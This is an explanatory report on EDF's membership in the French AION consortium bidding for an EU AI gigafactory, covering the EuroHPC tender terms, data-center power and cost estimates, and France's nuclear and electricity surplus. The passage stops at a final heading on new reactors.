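# EDF and French nuclear electricity in the AION bid for a European AI gigafactory

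## The AION bid and EDF's place in it

AION is a consortium of eight French companies preparing a bid to build an AI gigafactory in France. "AI gigafactory" is the European Union's name for a very large AI data center that public bodies support by buying computing time. EDF, France's state-owned electricity company, and seven technology, telecoms and investment companies announced the consortium's plans on 20 May 2026.

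EDF said it joined because French electricity is an asset for AI infrastructure and because it wants to contribute to a European project based in France. The announcement gave no commercial reason, though one is easy to infer. A data center that draws up to a gigawatt day and night would be a very large and steady customer for a company that sells the output of nuclear reactors. French nuclear power is also much of the bid's case for choosing France, because the country already generates most of its electricity at home and with low carbon emissions. But any competitor with a French site can make the same argument, and the May announcement gave AION no claim on EDF's output.

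The French state owns EDF outright, and EDF operates all 57 of the country's power reactors. In the joint press release on AION, EDF (2026) reported 515 terawatt-hours of low-carbon generation in 2025, about 95% of its total, and revenue of €113.3 billion. The generation figure covers the whole group, including its reactors in Britain, hydropower and other renewables, so French reactors alone produced less.

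A megawatt (MW) is a unit of power, the rate at which a machine draws or produces electricity, and a gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a unit of energy, the amount of electricity used or produced over a period. A data center drawing 1 GW continuously for the 8,760 hours of a year would use 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 TWh, which is about 1.7% of EDF's low-carbon output in 2025. One drawing 100 MW would use a tenth of that, 0.876 TWh. Both figures are upper limits, since a real data center does not run at its maximum all the time.

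### The EU programme

The European Commission announced the gigafactory programme in February 2025. According to LeMagIT's *Gigafactories IA en Europe*, the plan at the time was for four or five campuses of at least 1 GW each, with €20 billion in funding. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* reports that the tender instead provides for up to seven gigafactories and up to €10 billion of European and national money, which the Commission hopes will attract at least €20 billion from private investors.

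The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), through which the EU and participating countries jointly buy and operate supercomputers, runs the tender. Under its *Tender Specifications* (2026), each winning consortium signs a framework contract, and the EU and the host country then pay for a share of its computing time in instalments, for example over five years. The tender does not offer construction grants. The EU's contribution cannot exceed 17% of what the consortium spends on computing equipment, and one or more participating countries must contribute at least as much as the EU. EuroHPC puts the investment at no less than €4–5 billion per gigafactory.

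The consortium has to finance both construction and operation. Because public customers buy computing time at an agreed price, whatever the consortium pays for electricity comes out of its margin. This explains why a group of cloud, telecoms and investment companies would want to show early on that it included an electricity producer.

### Who belongs to AION

Scaleway, the cloud computing subsidiary of the French telecoms group Iliad, started AION in June 2025. *EDF joins alliance to support AI Gigafactory bid*, from World Nuclear News, reports that this followed an invitation from the EU and EuroHPC for companies to express interest in building gigafactories. The French business site Maddyness counted 76 expressions of interest, for 60 sites in 16 countries. These served to gauge the market and did not commit anyone to build.

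By May 2026 the consortium had eight members: Scaleway, Iliad, EDF, the telecoms operator Orange, the investment firm Ardian, the IT services group Capgemini, the data consultancy Artefact and the supercomputer maker Bull. The French state owns both EDF and Bull. It completed its purchase of Bull from the IT group Atos on 31 March 2026, according to The Standard's *French supercomputer maker Bull doubles output to boost Europe's AI ambitions*.

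Owning EDF should not give France a vote on the outcome. EuroHPC JU wrote in answers published before the tender that member states would have no role in evaluating or selecting bids, and should not discuss the content of future bids with particular consortia. Independent experts assess the tenders and EuroHPC's governing board makes the award.

EDF and the seven other members named 19 partners, among them the bank Crédit Agricole, the AI company Hugging Face, the public research institute Inria, the chip designer SiPearl and the data center operators Opcore and Verne. Press reports give a total of 28 companies, which is close to the combined number of members and partners. The large French companies missing from the group in May were the cloud company OVHcloud and Mistral AI, France's best-known developer of AI models. Scaleway's chief executive, Damien Lucas, told reporters that talks with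 Mistral were under way.

AION's members can also take part in other bids. Bull is a supplier to the Czech bid led by České Radiokomunikace, according to the Czech technology site Lupa.cz. Multiverse Computing, one of AION's named partners, has agreed to buy capacity from the Czech project, and the Spanish legal news site El Derecho lists it as a full member of Spain's consortium. Nokia, another AION partner, has joined a Nordic and Baltic bid. Since some of these companies are involved in several bids, their names on AION's list are weak evidence of commitment to a French site.

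Besides AION, a consortium called ÆTHER was in advanced talks in July 2026 over two campuses in France, near Strasbourg, according to ServerNews' *Консорциум ÆTHER готов взяться за реиндустриализацию и ИИ-возрождение Европы* (2026). The French government has pledged to order €100 million of computing capacity from whichever project EuroHPC selects on French soil, whether or not it is AION.

### A declaration first, a tender later

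The eight companies presented themselves on 20 May 2026, before the tender had opened. It had been planned for the end of 2025 and then for early 2026, and LeMagIT's report on the launch described it as still awaited. Crellin and Marchandon, reporting for Reuters that day, wrote accurately that AION "will seek" EU funding, but other outlets wrote that the consortium had already applied. The headline of ServerNews' *Французский консорциум AION подал заявку на строительство ИИ-гигафабрики в Европе* states in Russian that AION has submitted an application, a claim the site took from the trade publication Investment Monitor. The mistake is understandable because the companies wrote of launching "an ambitious bid for France". But they also called the alliance "the starting point of a project", which better describes what was a declaration of intent.

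EuroHPC opened the tender ten weeks later, on 30 July 2026, with a medium-scale lot 1 for up to four projects and a large-scale lot 2 for up to three. Agence Europe's list of countries places France in lot 1, alongside the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland and Poland. The French pledge of €100 million fits this, because it is exactly the minimum national contribution for the first phase of a lot 1 project and only half the minimum for lot 2. AION will therefore probably bid in lot 1, although the consortium has not announced it.

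The distinction matters for the deadline, which has moved several times and no longer falls on the same day for both lots.

| Date of change | Lot 1 (includes France) | Lot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July 2026 (launch) | 12 November 2026 | 12 November 2026 |
| 22 October 2026 (reported) | 3 December 2026 | 3 December 2026 |
| 5 November 2026 (notice) | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 |
| 25 November 2026 | 4 February 2027 | 30 December 2026 |

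EuroHPC first postponed the deadline after receiving no offers, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA tras no recibir ofertas* (2026). A 5 November notice on EuroHPC JU's tender page, *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), set the lot 1 deadline, which is the one that concerns AION, at 17:00 Luxembourg time on 4 February 2027 so that member states could finish their budget procedures and submit their financial commitments. The notice left the lot 2 deadline at 3 December. Three weeks later, EuroHPC moved the lot 2 deadline to 30 December, as ECO reported in *Futura gigafábrica de IA recebe autorização para ligação à rede elétrica* (2026), because bidders needed more time to prepare, according to El Derecho.

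As of early December 2026, there is no known report that AION has filed its bid. In mid-November, TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* mentioned the consortium in a survey of telecoms companies involved in bids, but did not mention a submission. An early filing would have helped AION little, because with the notice of 5 November EuroHPC discarded every draft and completed tender in its system and asked bidders to resubmit through new links.

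EuroHPC originally planned to choose the winners in early 2027 and have their gigafactories operating within 18 months of signing. A February deadline leaves little room for a decision that early. If AION won and signed in the middle of 2027, it would need working computers, and the electricity to run them, by about the end of 2028.

The public money at stake is modest compared with the cost of the project, which AION's members put at about €10 billion. The EU has set aside €100 million for the first phase of a lot 1 project, and up to €400 million more could follow in the second if the EU's next long-term budget provides it. If France matched both amounts, public orders would reach €1 billion, a tenth of the expected cost, with only €200 million of that in the first phase. Iliad has said it is ready to commit €4 billion. Ardian's Benoît Gaillochet told Reuters he expected the funding to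 combine private investors, bank loans and EU money.

### What EDF said, and what it left open

The companies make their claim about electricity in one sentence of the joint press release, writing that France has "abundant, affordable, sovereign and low-carbon electricity" thanks to a mix of mainly nuclear power and hydropower. World Nuclear News quotes the same sentence with "competitive" in place of "affordable". Competitive electricity may be cheaper than a neighboring country's but still expensive for a data center.

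EDF's own contribution to the release is a two-sentence statement by Béatrice Bigois, its senior executive in charge of customers and energy services. She counted "competitively-priced, sovereign and low-carbon electricity" among France's strengths and said that EDF "intends to fully contribute to this strategic momentum for Europe". Unlike the consortium, she did not also call the electricity abundant, but this may not mean much, since EDF put its name to the whole release. Four of the executives quoted mention low-carbon energy (those of Ardian, Capgemini, EDF and Orange), but only Bigois mentions the price of electricity.

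The release mentions no investment by EDF and no contract to supply the gigafactory. It also gives no site, price per megawatt-hour or reserved share of any reactor's output. The closest it comes to describing EDF's role is the phrase "expertise in energy", in a list of skills that the members bring collectively. By contrast, Scaleway said it would provide the cloud and AI platform, and Bull spoke of developing hardware and deploying its software.

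Journalists added some details that the release left out. ChannelNews, in *Scaleway embarque Ardian, Orange, EDF, Capgemini, Artefact et Bull dans son projet*, called EDF the project's "caution énergétique", roughly its energy guarantor. That is a fair guess at why the other members would want EDF in the bid, but EDF guaranteed nothing in the release. Crellin and Marchandon noted that in 2025 EDF had begun offering data center operators some of its old industrial sites with direct grid connections, but the companies did not link that offer to AION. LeMagIT reported that the gigafactory would consist of several data centers around France, including some of Orange's, Verne's and probably one that Opcore plans at Montereau, southeast of Paris. The release does not list any of these as a chosen site.

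The release does not even give the project's size. The figures in circulation come from Lucas, who said at the launch that the first phase would probably be around 100 MW and that the ultimate aim was a gigawatt.

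## What a gigawatt means in this project

Some sources put the size of AION's gigafactory at 200 MW, as opposed to the 100 MW and 1 GW that Lucas named in May 2026. The 200 MW figure dates from 2025, before EDF joined. According to BeBeez's *Ardian, Orange, EDF, Bull join Scaleway/Iliad's gigafactory consortium* (2026), a repost of an article from the trade publication DCD, Scaleway said around the time of its expression of interest that it wanted to install several clusters of next-generation processors with about 200 MW of capacity. Together they would equal more than 288,000 Nvidia H100s, an older AI chip that the industry uses as a yardstick.

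The 2025 figure reappeared in 2026 in The Next Web's *French companies bid $10bn for one of the EU's five planned AI gigafactory sites*, which relays a Bloomberg report of a bid worth roughly $10 billion for a 200 MW facility with the same 288,000 H100-equivalents. The article does not mention EDF, Orange, Ardian or Capgemini, and it still describes Bull as a subsidiary of Atos, so its details probably come from Scaleway's earlier announcement. It is unclear how the 200 MW relates to Lucas's two figures. It may be a stage on the way to a gigawatt, or a plan that the consortium has since dropped.

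AION would also spread the gigawatt across several data centers. LeMagIT contrasts this plan with Microsoft's Fairwater site in the United States, which it expects to reach 3.3 GW on its own in 2027. One candidate for AION is a campus that Ardian and the data center operator Verne have announced in the Paris region, with a first stage of more than 200 MW by 2030 and 500 MW in total, half of AION's gigawatt. But Ardian and Verne presented the campus as their own project, so AION could reach its target partly by counting data centers that its members and partners would have built anyway.

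### Four measures of power

A figure in megawatts can describe at least four things. Chip power is what the AI processors draw at full load. Total facility power adds the rest of the computing equipment (ordinary processors, memory, storage and network), cooling and electrical losses. Connection capacity is the power the grid operator has agreed to deliver at a site. The power the data center actually draws changes from hour to hour and usually stays below total facility power and connection capacity, but not necessarily below chip power.

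The IT load is the power that a data centre's computing equipment uses. Engineers measure the facility's efficiency by its power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is its total energy consumption divided by that of the computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.15, cooling and losses add 15% to the IT load.

EuroHPC JU expects bidders to deliver 85–90% of their grid capacity to computing equipment, so an IT load of 120 MW needs a connection of 133–141 MW. It is unclear from press reports whether the gigawatt Lucas mentioned is connection capacity or IT load. If it is connection capacity, 850–900 MW would reach the computers. If it is IT load, AION would need a connection of roughly 1.1–1.2 GW.

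### What it would consume in a year

A 1 GW data center would use 8.76 TWh a year if it always ran at full load. Assuming, for illustration, a load factor (the average power drawn divided by the maximum) of 80%, it would use about 7 TWh.

| Maximum power drawn | Full load, TWh a year | 80% load factor, TWh a year | Share of EDF's 515 TWh (at 80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW (AION's first phase) | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.14% |
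| 140 MW (roughly the tender's minimum for France) | 1.23 | 0.98 | 0.19% |
| 200 MW (Scaleway's 2025 figure) | 1.75 | 1.40 | 0.27% |
| 1 GW (AION's ultimate aim) | 8.76 | 7.01 | 1.4% |

The full gigawatt would use over 90% of the annual output of a 1,300 MW reactor, while the first phase would use about an eighth of the output of a 900 MW reactor. Most French reactors have roughly one of these two capacities, but they stop for refueling and maintenance and sometimes reduce their output when demand or prices are low. In recent years the French fleet has produced roughly two-thirds of what it would have produced at full power all year. At that rate, a 900 MW reactor produces about 5.3 TWh a year and a 1,300 MW reactor about 7.6 TWh.

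No reactor could serve such a customer alone, because a data center cannot shut down for weeks whenever the reactor refuels. The data center would draw on the whole fleet through the grid. Even the gigawatt would be a small share of EDF's annual output. Delivering that much power to a few specific sites is a harder problem.

### Can 200 MW run 288,000 H100-equivalents?

Dividing 200 MW by 288,000 gives 694 W per H100-equivalent. Nvidia rates the most powerful version of the H100 at up to 700 W, so 288,000 actual H100s would use all 200 MW, leaving nothing for servers, network or cooling. Scaleway's figures can only work with newer chips that do more computing per watt, and Scaleway did mention next-generation clusters.

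EuroHPC's tender documents allow a rough check of the claim because they score each chip relative to the H100. Nvidia's GB200 scores 3.44, its Vera Rubin 7.26 and AMD's MI455X 6.80. The MI455X draws 2,500 W, or about 370 W per H100-equivalent. Matching 288,000 H100s would take about 42,400 of these chips, drawing 106 MW. If 85–90% of a 200 MW connection goes to computing equipment, 64–74 MW would remain for computing equipment other than these chips. The claim is therefore plausible for 2026 hardware.

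The H100-equivalent figure depends heavily on how one compares new chips with older ones. EuroHPC's score gives 60% of its weight to calculations with 4-bit or 8-bit numbers, which recent chips have become especially fast at. A score based on more precise arithmetic could give the same machines a lower H100-equivalent. Scaleway also made its estimate before EuroHPC published its method, and may have used a different conversion.

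The tender's own requirements allow for far more power. EuroHPC asks for 120 MW of IT load to run 75,000 H100-equivalents, or 1,600 W each. At that ratio, 288,000 of them would need about 460 MW. But 75,000 H100-equivalents are only about 11,000 MI455X chips, which draw 28 MW, so a bidder using the latest hardware and meeting only the minimum would have trouble using 120 MW. EuroHPC lets bidders propose a lower IT load if they can justify it.

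### What €10 billion would build

LeMagIT gives the €10 billion budget for a full gigawatt, or €10 million per megawatt. The Next Web gives a similar sum, $10 billion, for 200 MW, or $50 million per megawatt. Exchange rates explain little of this fivefold difference. More likely, the lower figure leaves out most of the computing equipment that the higher one includes.

Two other figures support that reading. Ardian and Verne plan a 500 MW campus near Paris for €5 billion, again €10 million per megawatt. Verne houses its customers' computers, so this price probably covers land, buildings, power and cooling, but not the chips, which the tenants supply. EuroHPC sets a minimum of €4–5 billion per gigafactory, and the tender asks for 120 MW and 150 MW of IT load, which works out to about €33 million per megawatt. That figure includes some operating costs, so it is only an order of magnitude.

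At EuroHPC's rate of €33 million per megawatt, a fully equipped gigawatt would cost about €33 billion. €10 billion would pay for around 300 MW at that rate, or somewhat more than 200 MW at The Next Web's price. AION's members can therefore spend about €10 billion on a gigawatt of data center space without chips or on a much smaller AI gigafactory with them, but probably not on a fully equipped gigawatt. Iliad's €4 billion would cover roughly 120 MW at EuroHPC's rate, close to the first phase that Lucas described.

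Large customers could fill the gap as tenants, bringing their own processors. AION would not have to finance those processors, so a gigawatt would look less excessive, but the consortium would have less computing power of its own to sell.

### What the tender requires

The EU defines an AI gigafactory by its number of processors, not by its power, although Tom's Hardware described the plan as one for gigawatt data centers with 100,000 AI processors each. A gigafactory must have at least three to four times as many processors as Europe's most powerful AI Factory, the EU's name for its existing, smaller AI computing centers. EuroHPC uses the German supercomputer JUPITER as the reference and counts it as equivalent to about 24,000 H100s.

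| | Lot 1 (includes France) | Lot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum H100-equivalents, phase 1 | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Indicative power, phase 1 | 15–30 MW | 20–50 MW |
| Minimum H100-equivalents, phase 2 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Minimum IT load, phase 2 | 120 MW | 150 MW |
| Size at which points for scale stop rising | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Maximum EU purchases, both phases | €500 million | €1 billion |

Lucas's 100 MW first phase is therefore more than three times what EuroHPC expects of a lot 1 project at the start, and close to what it requires after expansion. He spoke before the tender appeared, so his "first phase" may not match EuroHPC's. If AION opened with 100 MW, it could house about 144,000 H100-equivalents at Scaleway's ratio, or 62,500 at the tender's, which allows more power for each one. AION would earn full marks for scale in phase 1 in either case, because the points stop rising at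 50,000.

A bid spread over several French sites must also include one that reaches 75,000 H100-equivalents by itself in phase 2, so AION could not qualify by adding up a dozen medium-sized data centers. The EU buys computing time only from the largest site. AION could start at one site and move the EU's share to a bigger one for phase 2 if it justified the change in its bid.

EuroHPC awards up to 8 of the 100 technical points for power infrastructure and rejects any bid that scores below 5 on it. Bidders need connection agreements that cover firm capacity up to 120 MW within phase 2 and state the voltage, the allocated power and the dates it becomes available. They also need studies showing that the grid has room, a schedule for transformers and other slow-to-deliver equipment, and backup power for 48–72 hours. Most of this has to come from RTE, which runs France's high-voltage grid, so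 EDF's membership in AION does not by itself satisfy the requirement.

**Efficiency and sourcing.** Another 10 technical points depend on sustainability. A quarter of them are for power usage effectiveness (PUE), which EuroHPC rates excellent at 1.10 or below and poor above 1.25. Long-term power purchase agreements count for 15%, and only signed contracts that add new generation get the top grade. The share of renewable electricity counts for 20%. EuroHPC's general criteria also accept low-carbon energy, but a contract for the output of EDF's existing reactors would not obviously earn the top grade on either measure. Together, the two measures are worth only 0.7 points out of 100 in the final ranking. Cheap electricity could matter more, because the price AION offers for computing time decides a quarter of the final score.

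The winners have 18 months to begin operating. That period ends with an audit by EuroHPC, and public payments begin only once EuroHPC has accepted the installation. Every month of delay in the electricity connection would therefore postpone AION's guaranteed income. For phase 2, the consortium gets at most 12 months from the release of the additional funds, so it would need to have most of the larger connection under way before the funds are released. RTE would have to say whether the French grid can meet these deadlines.

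### France's pledge and the gigawatt

France's €100 million is for the smaller format. Antena 3, a Romanian broadcaster citing Politico, reports that Denmark, Poland and the Czech Republic each pledged the same amount for a "smaller" gigafactory, while Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain each plan €200 million for a larger one. Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories* adds that the French money is in addition to the country's own AI programmes.

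A late switch to lot 2 looks unlikely. According to EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), a non-binding presentation given before the tender opened, member states had to commit to one lot or the other. Partner countries may contribute to the €200 million that lot 2 requires, but the only pledge reported for a French site is €10 million from Ireland, which would bring the total to €110 million.

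EuroHPC sets no maximum size in either lot, so AION could build a full gigawatt in lot 1 if it found the money. But it would earn no extra points for scale beyond 100,000 H100-equivalents, and EU purchases are capped at €500 million. Under the 17% rule, a project reaches that cap with about €2.9 billion of computing equipment. If a gigawatt with its chips costs €33 billion, the €1 billion that the EU and France might spend together would cover about 3% of the total, compared with 10% of the €10 billion budget. Germany, by contrast, has already set aside another €800 million for expansion, according to Antena 3.

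Under lot 1, AION would thus have to deliver about 120 MW of IT load, or roughly a seventh of a gigawatt at the grid connection. The other 860 MW or so would depend on commercial customers. Open Future, a European digital policy group, argues in *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) that the customers with enough demand to support investments of this size are likely to include the American cloud companies that the programme is meant to make Europe less dependent on. EuroHPC allows such companies to take capacity in a gigafactory. Their electricity demand would be worth as much to EDF as anyone else's, but AION would find it harder to present a gigawatt used largely by them as a European alternative.

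## Whether France has nuclear electricity to spare

France produced 547.5 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to *BE 2025*, the annual review by the grid operator RTE. RTE puts net exports (exports minus imports) at a record 92.3 TWh, more than Belgium consumes in a year. At one gigawatt, AION's gigafactory would use at most 8.76 TWh a year, less than a tenth of those net exports.

This supports the consortium's claim that French electricity is abundant, but "abundant" can mean several things. A country has a yearly surplus when it produces more in a year than it consumes. It has an hourly surplus when its power stations could produce more in a given hour than anyone wants to buy. Firm capacity is the power the grid operator can count on when demand peaks, which in France happens on cold winter days. A data center runs day and night, so a large yearly surplus does not guarantee it enough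 power on a January evening.

### The yearly surplus

| TWh | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Production | 547.5 | 284.3 |
| of which nuclear | 373 | 189.8 |
| Consumption | about 450 | 229 |
| Net exports | 92.3 | 51.0 |

The surplus is still growing. Net exports in the first half of 2026 were the highest for any first half, up from 37.8 TWh a year earlier, according to RTE's *Bilan du premier semestre 2026* (2026). On average, France exported 11.7 GW, about twelve times the power AION hopes to use.

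Production has recovered since 2022, when many reactors stopped, and wind and solar farms have multiplied. Consumption remains about 5% below its 2014–2019 average. Adjusted for weather, it rose 1% in the first half of 2026. RTE's Olivier Houvenagel, quoted in Journal de l'Économie's *Électricité : RTE confirme l'absence de risque de pénurie cet hiver* (2026), sees no strong structural change in demand.

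The surplus is of electricity in general, not nuclear electricity specifically. In 2025, French reactors produced almost 80 TWh less than the country consumed. In the first half of 2026, wind and solar farms supplied 45.4 TWh, nearly as much as France's net exports. Without that output, France would have had little to export unless EDF had generated more from its reactors.

EDF does not expect its reactors to produce more in the next few years. Its *Estimated nuclear generation in France* forecasts 350–370 TWh for both 2026 and 2027, below the 373 TWh of 2025, and 345–375 TWh for 2028. The 2028 range is wider because EDF is less sure of demand and of how often it will have to reduce reactor output. Vos Actualités' *8 térawattheures de plus* (2026) reported that EDF kept these forecasts after a good first half. EDF also wants the fleet to be able to produce more than 400 TWh a year, but actual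 output would depend on finding buyers.

The electricity that France exports already has buyers, and about a third of it ends up in Italy. If AION used some of it, France would export less, which would affect carbon emissions abroad. Strictly speaking, the only unused electricity is what EDF could produce but does not.

### Why EDF turns its reactors down

EDF calls this practice modulation and defines it as running a reactor below its maximum power, or shutting it down, for reasons other than refueling, maintenance, breakdowns and environmental or regulatory limits (EDF, 2026). Shutting down a reactor because a river is too warm therefore does not count as modulation.

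The usual cause is a sunny day with low demand. Solar farms produce the most around noon, and offices and factories use little electricity on a spring weekend. Prices fall as sellers compete for the few remaining buyers. It makes economic sense to turn down reactors first, because they use fuel, while solar and wind farms cost almost nothing to run. If there is still too much electricity, many wind and solar farms also switch off. This cut their output by 2.5 TWh in the first half of 2026.

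EDF can lower its reactors' output only to a certain point. Depending on its condition, a reactor may be able to drop to 25% of its power or may have to stay at 100%. Reactors near the end of a fuel cycle are among the least flexible. In the first half of 2026, the running reactors produced 43.7 GW on average, and their minimum output under normal conditions averaged 36.6 GW.

According to EDF, modulation rose from 15 TWh in 2019 to more than 30 TWh in 2024. RTE's ten-year outlook, *Bilan prévisionnel 2025-2035* (2025), attributes about 12 TWh of modulation in 2024 to a lack of buyers and forecasts that this amount will reach 20–30 TWh by 2027. EDF also turns reactors down to help keep the grid stable and to save fuel for when electricity is worth more. Fuel saved on a spring afternoon can produce electricity later, so a terawatt-hour of modulation does not always reduce annual output by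 a terawatt-hour. RTE notes that this would require EDF to combine most of the market-driven reductions with those it already makes to manage fuel, and that it is still unclear how far EDF can do so.

In the first half of 2026 total modulation fell to about 10 TWh, from 15–20 TWh a year earlier, because EDF had more reactors running that it could not easily turn down. There was still often too much electricity, and the number of hours with negative prices, when producers pay others to take their electricity, rose from 363 to 407.

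**Cost of modulation.** EDF's February 2026 report on modulation does not say how much it costs the company, as van Evert (2026) of the anti-nuclear group WISE points out. Le Figaro (2026) mentioned an initial estimate of €4 billion a year. If that refers to about 30 TWh of modulation, it comes to €133 per megawatt-hour, more than twice the average French market price in the first half of 2026. EDF turns reactors down mostly when prices are very low, so lost sales alone could not explain such a figure. Either it includes large costs for wear, maintenance or organization, or it is too high. Le Figaro also reported that people close to the prime minister compared the 30 TWh with a record of 50 TWh in 1994, so large amounts of modulation are not new.

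A data center drawing a constant 1 GW would have used about 4.3 TWh in the first half of 2026, but only about 0.4 TWh of that during the 407 hours with negative prices. EDF also reduces reactor output when prices are low but positive, so the share of the data center's electricity that would otherwise have gone unused would be somewhat higher, though probably still less than half. A customer that used electricity only on sunny afternoons would make better use of the surplus, but AI chips are too expensive to leave idle for the rest of the day.

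### One gigawatt on three kinds of day

On the sunny Sunday of 26 April 2026, the French wholesale electricity price fell as low as −€479 per megawatt-hour, and on the 1 May public holiday it fell to −€499. Between noon and 4 p.m. on 1 May, French reactors produced 32 GW on average, about 1 GW above the minimum output they could reach that day. A year earlier, that minimum was 19 GW, because more reactors were shut down and more of those still running were flexible.

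On such an afternoon, EDF could have supplied an extra gigawatt of demand by turning some reactors down less. That would have helped, but the surplus was much larger. RTE calculates that at 1:30 p.m. on 1 May, supply or demand would have had to shift by about 2.4 GW to raise the price to around −€1, and by about 8 GW to make it positive.

The benefit would also have lasted only while the sun was shining. Negative-price episodes on weekends and holidays lasted six and a half hours on average, measured by hourly prices. For the rest of the day, the data center would have used electricity that EDF could have sold to someone else.

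On the evening of 6 January 2026, after several days of temperatures well below normal, French demand reached 90.5 GW, its highest level since 2018. France was a net importer for more than 21 hours in a row, by up to 8 GW, although it exported a record amount over the half-year.

EDF normally runs every available reactor in such weather, so AION's gigawatt would have come from imports, gas-fired power stations or dams. It would not have caused a shortage, as RTE explains that France imported because power stations abroad were cheaper than the unused ones at home. Each one-degree drop in winter temperature adds 2.0–2.4 GW to French demand, so a 1 GW data center would have added about as much as a half-degree drop.

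French law allows electricity demand to exceed supply for no more than three hours a year on average across the situations that RTE simulates. In its December 2025 outlook, RTE estimated that France had 8–10 GW more firm capacity than it needed to meet this standard. AION's gigawatt would use a tenth or a little more of that margin. The estimate assumes that gas and other fossil-fuel power stations that run only at peak times will stay open, so France relies on more than nuclear power in winter.

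RTE also considers the risk of shortages very low for the winter of 2026–27. According to Révolution Énergétique's *Le réseau électrique français aborde l'hiver sans craintes* (2026), RTE expects about 54 GW of reactors to be available by late January. But French reservoirs are only half full after a dry summer, instead of the usual 70%. Dam operators are saving water for the coldest days, which means burning more gas at other times.

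Many French reactors take cooling water from rivers and return it warmer. Environmental rules limit how warm a river may become, so EDF has to reduce output or stop reactors in very hot weather. In 2026 these rules made up to 8 GW unavailable in late June and up to 9 GW in mid-July, out of the roughly 45 GW that RTE had expected for the summer.

Air conditioning raises demand at the same time, but much less than heating does in winter. Demand peaked at about 59 GW on 24 June. Solar farms can supply around 20 GW at midday in summer, but France relies more on gas and imports after sunset. RTE reported comfortable margins throughout the heatwaves, so another gigawatt of demand should not have endangered the national supply.

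It could still have caused local problems. The nuclear safety authority temporarily relaxed the limits on warm water discharged by the Bugey plant, near Lyon, because the grid in the southeast needed the plant's electricity. France as a whole had enough, but RTE could not easily replace Bugey's output with power from elsewhere.

The heatwaves were mainly a financial problem for EDF. Partly because of them, it forecast in July that its operating profit before depreciation would fall by about 10% in 2026, according to Boursorama's *La rentabilité d'EDF affectée par les canicules* (2026).

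### When many reactors stop at once

The surplus is only a few years old. In late 2021 EDF discovered stress corrosion, a form of cracking, in the pipes of one of its reactors, and in 2022 it had to keep many reactors shut down for inspection and repair. French reactors produced only about 279 TWh that year, and France imported more electricity than it exported. That autumn, 35–40 GW of nuclear capacity was available, about 10 GW less than at the same time in 2026.

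Russia's invasion of Ukraine had already made gas scarce and expensive. In September, RTE placed the electricity supply under high vigilance for the whole autumn and winter. In November, RTE's *Analyse passage hiver 2022-2023* (2022) focused on the four weeks to mid-December, an unusually early period of risk. Mild weather, energy saving and imports helped France get through the winter without rotating power cuts.

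Nuclear output in 2022 was 94 TWh lower than in 2025, so an equally bad year would eliminate a surplus as large as the one in 2025. The risk exists partly because France built its reactors in large series of the same design. This made them cheaper to build and operate, but a fault in one can mean checking or stopping many others. RTE allows for such a fault in its outlook by testing a case in which nuclear output stays at about 320 TWh a year, 45 TWh below its central assumption.

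A data center would probably have kept running in 2022, because France avoided power cuts. But the consortium could not have counted on spare nuclear electricity, and without a long-term contract it would have paid crisis prices.

### How long the surplus could last

RTE has two main scenarios for French electricity demand. In the faster one, France meets its climate and industrial targets by replacing oil and gas with electricity, and in the slower one it misses them. RTE has also tested what would happen if demand stopped growing until 2030.

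| French consumption, TWh | 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast electrification | 445–450 | 510 | 580 |
| Slow electrification | 445–450 | 470 | 505 |
| No growth (test case) | 445–450 | 445 | – |

New wind and solar farms currently add almost 10 TWh a year to production. If that continued and nuclear output stayed level, France would produce about 50 TWh more in 2030 than in 2025. The yearly surplus would shrink to roughly 80 TWh in 2030 and 60 TWh in 2035 if electrification were fast, but would grow to about 120 TWh by 2030 if it were slow. France could not export all of that, because its neighbors are building solar farms too and RTE does not expect net exports to rise much above 100 TWh. Either EDF would have to turn its reactors down more often, or the government would have to slow the construction of wind and solar farms.

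These are rough calculations, and RTE is more cautious about the later years. According to Enerdata's *RTE warns of prolonged power overcapacity in France through 2028* (2025), RTE considers overcapacity likely to last until 2027–2028. AION would probably not start its first computers before about the end of 2028, and the full gigawatt would come later.

Firm capacity could run short sooner than yearly production. In the fast scenario, France would need another 2–4 GW for winter peaks by 2030, even though it would still export a lot of electricity over the year. RTE says batteries and flexible demand could provide some of this, but long cold spells without wind would also require dams, gas-fired power stations or more reliable reactors. In the slow scenario, France would need little or no extra capacity if wind and solar power continued to grow and most existing gas plants stayed open.

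Data centers in France use about 5 TWh a year, and RTE's scenarios add only 6–10 TWh by 2030. This increase looks low given the number of planned projects. By mid-June 2026, companies had signed contracts with RTE for 33 GW of future connections, of which 72%, or about 24 GW, was for data centers. About 5 GW of this data center capacity is due before 2030. The 24 GW may include sites that AION would use, but it excludes the data centers announced at the latest Choose France investment summit.

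RTE's estimates are low for two reasons. It expects companies to abandon or delay many of their projects, and it has found that existing data centers draw only about 20% of the power they have reserved. An AI data center may draw much more, because its owner has a strong incentive to keep expensive chips busy. The result depends heavily on this assumption:

| Average power drawn, as a share of the connection | 5 GW due before 2030, TWh a year | All 24 GW, TWh a year |
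|---|---|---|
| 20% (RTE's figure for existing sites) | 9 | 42 |
| 50% | 22 | 105 |
| 80% | 35 | 168 |

If companies built all 24 GW and used an average of 44% of it, they would consume as much as France's entire net exports in 2025. That is unlikely to happen soon. Until recently, a company could reserve a connection without committing much money, and RTE complains of "phantom" projects that take up room on the grid. Newer contracts under the fast-track procedure for large data centers require companies to pay more in advance, so RTE considers these projects more likely to go ahead.

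Even a part of the total, such as new data centers drawing a steady 8–10 GW, would use 70–88 TWh a year, which is most of today's yearly surplus. It would also use up the whole winter margin. France could therefore accommodate AION's gigawatt fairly easily, but not ten projects of that size without building more power stations or reducing demand at peak times. AION would compete for the surplus with other data centers, electric cars, heating and industry.

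### New reactors would come too late

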